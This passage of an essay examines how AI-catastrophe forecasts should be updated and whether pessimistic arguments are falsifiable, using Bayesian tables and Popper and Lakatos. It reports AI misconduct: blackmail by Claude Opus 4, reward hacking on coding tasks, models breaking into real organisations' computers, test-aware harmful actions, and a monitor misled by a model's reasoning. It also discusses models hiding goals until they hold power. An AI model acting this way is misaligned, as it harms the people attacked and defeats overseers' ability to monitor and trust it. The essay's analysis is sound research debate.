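Trying to be consistent can lead people to defend a bad estimate. Carlsmith described a sceptic with Thorstad's figure who sees a frightening demonstration and is inclined to say 20%. The sceptic notices that they should have thought this a one-in-a-million development, so they keep their estimate low to avoid looking inconsistent. Carlsmith thought this would be a mistake, because the old figure may have been much too low. The sceptic had also never worked out probabilities for what they would think later.

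Carlsmith illustrated the point with the question of whether the next American president will be a potato. A person pressed for a number says one in 10⁵⁰, hears that this is silly, and changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The estimate has grown ten-billion-fold without any new evidence about potatoes, because the person had no settled number in the first place. Carlsmith considered AI risk a much better subject for estimates than this, but he still advised people to say "oops" and move to the better figure. He suspected that embarrassment and group loyalty held people back more than respect for their old probabilities did.

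But this advice lets forecasters excuse any change by saying "I was wrong", even a change that comes from fashion or fear. An admission of error is more convincing if someone could have found the error at the time and if it explains roughly how far the estimate moved. Carlsmith's admission meets the first condition, since Kokotajlo had made nearly the same criticism of the 2021 draft. It meets the second less well, because it would have justified almost any total above 5%. Robins's admission meets the second condition better, since his 9% ceiling was a definite flaw and the effect of removing it is easy to calculate.

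Repeated corrections in the same direction are harder to reconcile with the rule. Someone who keeps finding that they underestimated the risk can start to expect the same again, and should then raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith reported becoming more pessimistic again in November 2025, after thinking through a plan for safe superintelligence. Two corrections in the same direction are weak evidence of a pattern, since two coin tosses agree half the time, but a third or fourth would be a reason to ask why he had not anticipated it.

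### Timothy Gowers and the book he avoided

The mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers changed his mind about how seriously to take extinction risk from AI, but he did not start with a numerical estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says that climate change had long worried him more. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, where he argued mainly that, roughly, an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now regards his arguments from that time as ones people think of when they first consider the subject, and which have well-known replies. He began to study those replies after agreeing to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

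Gowers had been avoiding the subject, partly because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he didn't want. He compares this to his refusal to read the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He put off reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book for similar reasons.

A person who avoids a book because it might persuade them is predicting that their beliefs might change. Suppose they put the risk at 2% and think there is a 50% chance that reading the book would raise their estimate to 10%. Their average estimate after reading would then be at least 5%, so if they expect the book's arguments to be good, they should raise their estimate before opening it. They can consistently stay at 2% if they think the book would persuade them by rhetoric, just as the person with a flying phobia can ignore the fear they will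 feel on the plane.

Gowers eventually read the book, finishing it within a day, and found it better than he had expected. He had also learned disturbing details that he had earlier been too lazy to look up about an AI-driven break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position on the risk, and he doesn't claim that his thoughts about it are original. Others had made many of the arguments years earlier, so the timing of his essay depends on when he chose to study them as well as on what AI systems did in 2026.

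## Whether any observation could have lowered the estimates

Some critics think that people who worry about AI treat every observation as support for their view. With the six premises, that would mean counting more capable models as support for Timelines and Incentives, and bad behaviour by those models as support for Alignment difficulty and the premises after it. Good behaviour would never count against the premises, because the models might be too weak to do harm or might be pretending to be safe. If Carlsmith and his reviewers had reasoned like this, their estimates could only have risen, and nobody could learn anything from the increases.

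Carlsmith's published argument lists developments that ought to reassure people, most of which had not happened by December 2026. But he has published no new figures for the separate premises, so nobody can check whether good news ever lowered any of his estimates for them.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't be tested. It does not discuss Carlsmith. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction because they think today's training methods will give AI systems alien preferences. Barnett and his co-authors asked for a theory that also makes predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, and did not require a hostile superintelligence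 as proof. They called a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

Millions of people talk to AI models every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly talk is not much evidence, because developers trained the models to talk that way and many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning could cast suspicion on anyone. In their example, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but it would be silly to suspect a plot without specific evidence of one.

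The comparison is less fair than it looks, because colleagues who poison people are extremely rare and nobody trained this one to hand out cookies. An employer who rejected every applicant who came without cookies would learn much less about the character of those who remained, but would still learn something. The same is true of models trained to be friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say that good behaviour is weak evidence of good motives, but not that it is no evidence.

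They also cite six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence of alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, and antisemitic messages from the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answered that all of these are rare and distinctly human. They set aside the stranger behaviour models show when users try to trick them, because they saw no reason to expect such inputs to be typical for a superintelligent system.

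Their own view is then open to the charge they were making, because if "human drives" can explain both kindness and blackmail, it is hard to think of any misbehaviour that would count against the theory. Human drives would not make a system safe either. One reader commenting on a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues thought a single superintelligent human would also be very dangerous, simply because that person would want things other people do not.

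The risks that Barnett and colleagues found most plausible were those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by cheating. Their essay came out in November 2025, before Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' computers. By their standard, unauthorised attacks on outside systems now deserve more concern than they did then.

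Another commenter defended the pessimists by saying that their argument is logical rather than empirical. In the commenter's view, if a person can think of a deceptive strategy that today's models are too weak to carry out, a stronger model might find it too, so its absence today isn't reassuring. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Both points are reasonable, but logic alone can only show what a system with certain goals would do, and an estimate also needs a probability that training will produce those goals.

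### What Popper and Lakatos would ask

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity, which astronomers could have refuted during the solar eclipse of 1919, with Alfred Adler's psychology. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Someone who calls a model misaligned when it behaves badly, and misaligned but cunning when it behaves well, is also making a claim that no behavior could refute.

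Carlsmith's conclusion is falsifiable in Popper's sense. It will be false if nobody can build APS systems by 2070, or if people can build them and humanity is still in control at that date. In the 2021 report, he wrote that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false.

However, most of the premises are hard to refute early. Easy, reliable alignment methods could refute Alignment difficulty before any disaster, and a lasting preference for specialised tools could refute Incentives. But nobody can observe how people respond to a trillion dollars of damage until it has happened. For Catastrophe, Carlsmith considered whether intelligent systems will converge on good values as they understand more. He doubted it, because a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.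 Evidence of such convergence among very different AI systems would be a reason to lower his 95% estimate.

A credence is harder to test than a premise. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but no such records exist for the end of human control. People can still examine whether someone who puts the risk at 5% would lower that estimate given the right evidence.

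Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who admired Popper's work, thought scientists are right to keep a good theory after one failed prediction. In a 1970 essay, he imagined an astronomer who finds a planet straying from the path Newton's theory predicts. The astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is pulling it. When telescopes find nothing, he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet. When a satellite finds no dust, he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the instruments.

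Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of changes to a theory. A research programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain what people already know. A change that protects a theory from a failed prediction and adds nothing testable is an ad hoc rescue. Proposing an unseen planet need not be an ad hoc rescue. Astronomers proposed one in 1846 to explain the movements of Uranus, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune.

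"The model is too weak" and "the model is hiding its goals" can both explain why a model behaves well, so it matters when people proposed them and whether anyone can test them. Carlsmith included the second in his 2021 report, before ChatGPT was released and turned out to be polite. He wrote that a misaligned system might behave well long after its release, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of detection. Its incentives might change later, for example if other misaligned systems had disrupted civilisation. He expected only some systems to have a reason to deceive people.

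Both explanations have testable consequences. If models behave well because they are weak, their bad behaviour should grow more serious as they become more capable. If they behave well because they recognise tests, they should behave worse when they think a situation is real. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply by a commenter signing as S.K., combines the two explanations. It proposes that current models probably know when people are testing them and are unlikely to attempt an escape or a takeover unless they know it could succeed.

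The 2026 results give this explanation mixed support. Models had become capable enough to break into real computers, which fits the claim that earlier models were too weak to do so. But two of Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were simulated, which is the opposite of faking good behaviour for a test. This is some evidence that those two models were not deceiving their testers, but it does not rule out deception by other models.

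A more direct check would be to examine a model's internals to find out what goals it has. Thorstad observes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret, despite recent advances. Until that changes, nobody can prove that a model has no hidden goal, and someone who suspects one can keep suspecting it even after many good results.

By Lakatos's standard, the argument has done well so far, because companies chose general agents and small accidents came first, as Carlsmith had expected. The High-impact failures and Disempowerment stages remain untested, but that does not count as degeneration by the same standard.

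### Why a failed test can count for more than a passed one

An estimate can legitimately move a long way on bad news and hardly at all on good news, though critics are right to be suspicious of this pattern. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a new system is misaligned. They expect 98% of aligned systems to pass a certain safety test, but also 80% of misaligned ones, because many of those would hide the problem or never meet the situation that reveals it. The table shows what they should expect from 1,000 such systems.

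| | Pass | Fail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Aligned | 588 | 12 | 600 |
| Share that are misaligned | 35% | 87% | 40% |

A pass lowers the estimate from 40% to 35%, while a failure raises it to 87%. These unequal changes are legitimate because a pass is almost ten times as likely as a failure, so the expected change is zero, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

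The two possible results of a test cannot both legitimately raise the estimate. Suppose the same person took a pass as a sign of the system's cunning, and moved to 45% after a pass and 87% after a failure. The average of those figures, weighted by how likely each result is, is about 49%, so the person's estimate before the test should not have been 40%.

Passing a behavioural test can be evidence that a system is misaligned. Suppose 99% of misaligned systems would pass, because they work especially hard to please their testers, but only 95% of aligned systems would. A pass then raises the estimated probability of misalignment from 40% to 41%, and a failure lowers it to about 12%. Anyone who counts a pass as evidence of misalignment must therefore count a failure as evidence of alignment, which hardly anyone does. Similarly, anyone who thinks a pass is uninformative because both kinds of system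 are equally likely to pass must also ignore failures of the same test.

Much of the argument about deception is about how to count repeated good results. In the first example, if each test were independent, ten passes in a row would lower the estimate from 40% to about 8%. If instead the same systems passed every time, because the misaligned ones had learned to recognise tests, the estimate would stay at 35% however many tests followed. The millions of friendly conversations that Barnett and colleagues describe could therefore be a great deal of evidence or little more than one observation. To find out which, researchers need to vary the tests, especially the cues they give a model about who is watching.

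### The signs that should have reassured people

In his May 2023 essay, Carlsmith compared a sceptic about AI risk with a scientist who doesn't believe in God. God could appear to her at any moment in a tower of flames, so each moment without flames should make her very slightly more confident in her atheism. He argued that people who think an AI catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to grow more confident too, and he listed six developments that might comfort them. He meant the list to challenge sceptics to say what they expected to see. He did not attach probabilities to it or offer it as a test of his own estimate.

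| Reassuring sign | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Another AI winter, a long slump in progress and investment | Had not appeared |
| A lot of progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside | Some advances, but models remained hard to interpret |
| Better training from human feedback, which lets people oversee behaviour they cannot understand | Had not appeared in any reliable form |
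| No signs of deception or reward hacking | Researchers had found both |
| Slow, gradual and well-coordinated progress | Progress was fast and companies were competing |
| Peer review that clears up the supposed confusions | Peer-reviewed publication, but no agreement |

AI progress was faster than almost every group of forecasters expected, so there was neither an AI winter nor slow progress to lower the estimates. Companies did improve their models gradually, over many successive versions, which could give some comfort to anyone who had feared a sudden jump. On coordination, Anthropic withdrew its conditional promise to slow down or stop.

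The entry on oversight depends partly on judgement. AI monitors were catching many problems, but Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning had misled one of them, so when people didn't understand an action, they could not yet rely on monitors to judge it.

Peer review is the only sign that has clearly appeared in some form. The peer-reviewed volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) contains the shorter version of Carlsmith's report, and Thorstad, one of the book's editors, has since published his objections to the argument. Academic scrutiny has made the disagreement clearer but has not produced the refutation that some sceptics expected.

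The absence of these signs is a reason for more worry, at least for people who had expected them. In another invented case, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and thinks that a certain reassuring sign has a 40% chance of appearing if there will be no catastrophe, but only a 10% chance if there will be one. Seeing the sign would lower their estimate to 1.3%, so not seeing it by the expected date should raise it to 7.3%. The six signs overlap, however, so nobody should count each absence as a separate piece of bad news. For example, an AI winter and slow progress are nearly the same event, and both bear mainly on Timelines.

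The list also leaves out good news. Carlsmith noted in 2023 that some pessimists had been slightly but pleasantly surprised by how sympathetic the public was to concern about AI. Models had become much better at following instructions, and Barnett and colleagues attributed this to developers finding and fixing problems in successive versions. Robins had become more hopeful that people would stop a misaligned system because the first serious incidents were small.

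Some estimates also fell, including the superforecasters' medians for the last three premises, and Carlsmith moved partly towards their forecasts. These cases show that the estimates could go down, but not that good behaviour by models lowered them.

### Carlsmith's criticism of one-sided evidence

Carlsmith recalled overhearing someone in 2018 who worried about AI systems developing unintended goals. This person said, roughly, that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Carlsmith allowed that the remark was offhand, but objected that this is "not how it works". He was equally critical of people who make no confident predictions about anything before the disaster and then claim credit for any bad news.

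He did not expect warning signs for every danger. He mentioned "King Lear problems", named after Shakespeare's king, who judges his daughters by what they say while he still has a kingdom to give them. Their behaviour changes once they have power, and an AI system's might too. For this danger, good behaviour by a system under human control is weak evidence, much as a pass is in the first invented example.

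After any good result, anyone can appeal to King Lear and argue that the danger is still hidden. Carlsmith answered that only some of the danger is hidden in this way, so people should expect clues and look hard for them. This is sensible, but he did not say how much is hidden. Two people could therefore accept everything he wrote and still respond differently to years of good results. One who thinks 20% of the danger is hidden should become far less worried, while one who thinks 95% is hidden should barely change their mind.

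### Whether the premises changed to fit events

Someone who wanted to protect the argument could have changed its premises as events unfolded, for example by weakening the definition of an APS system until GPT-4 met it, or by replacing 2070 with a vaguer date. Readers can check for such changes by comparing the report with the shorter version that Carlsmith released in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out.

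| | 2021 report | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2070 | 2070 |
| Type of system | Advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness | The same three properties |
| Number of premises | Six | Six |
| Damage in High-impact failures | More than $1 trillion in the full statement, no amount in the abstract | No amount in the premise as Thorstad reproduces it |
| Overall estimate | About 5%, with a later note of above 10% | Above 10% |

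Thorstad reproduces the shorter version's six premises almost exactly, and they match the abstract of the 2021 report nearly word for word. He describes the 2021 argument as a slightly expanded form of the shorter version's argument. *Summary* (rileyharris, 2023), a digest of the shorter version, gives the same three properties and the same deadline.

The one important difference is that the shorter wording omits the trillion-dollar threshold and requires only that systems seek power "in high-impact ways". Someone could argue that the break-ins of 2026 already meet that requirement, although they came nowhere near the original threshold. But the 2021 abstract had used the same phrase, so Carlsmith did not loosen the premise in response to events. He had also explained in 2021 that he did not make every premise precise because, although precision would make disagreement easier to settle, it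 could leave out scenarios that matter.

The comparison therefore shows that he did not rewrite the argument to suit ChatGPT. It cannot show how he would treat later evidence, because he wrote the shorter version before the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

A view can also change without the wording changing. Carlsmith had cited a Metaculus date of 2038 in support of Timelines, and rileyharris reports that this date had moved to 2027 by September 2023. In the shorter version, Carlsmith describes that premise as "more likely than not", which fits 95% as well as his original 65%.

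### What the missing figures prevent anyone from checking

The conclusion of the shorter version also describes the middle stages of the argument in words. Carlsmith calls it "quite plausible" that alignment will be difficult, and plausible that people will deploy misaligned systems with catastrophic results and that efforts to contain them will fail. These statements correspond to Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Disempowerment.

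If he had kept his 2021 figures for Timelines, Incentives and Catastrophe, the other three premises would have needed to average about 59% to reach a total of 10%, compared with about 47% in 2021. (These are geometric means, because the probabilities are multiplied.) If he had instead raised Timelines and Incentives to 95% each, an average of about 49% would have been enough. The word "plausible" fits both the first case, in which he would have become clearly more pessimistic about alignment and people's ability to respond, and the second, in which he would hardly have changed his mind about either.

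For the same reason, readers can't tell whether Carlsmith weighs good and bad results consistently or counts only the bad ones. Anthropic's tests in 2026 found that its newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had. If his figure for Alignment difficulty rose after the original incident, it should probably have fallen a little after that improvement, unless he had already expected it or thought the newer models were only better at recognising tests. Separate figures from before the incident, after it and after the later tests would show how his estimate moved, but readers have only "above 10%" and "double-digit".
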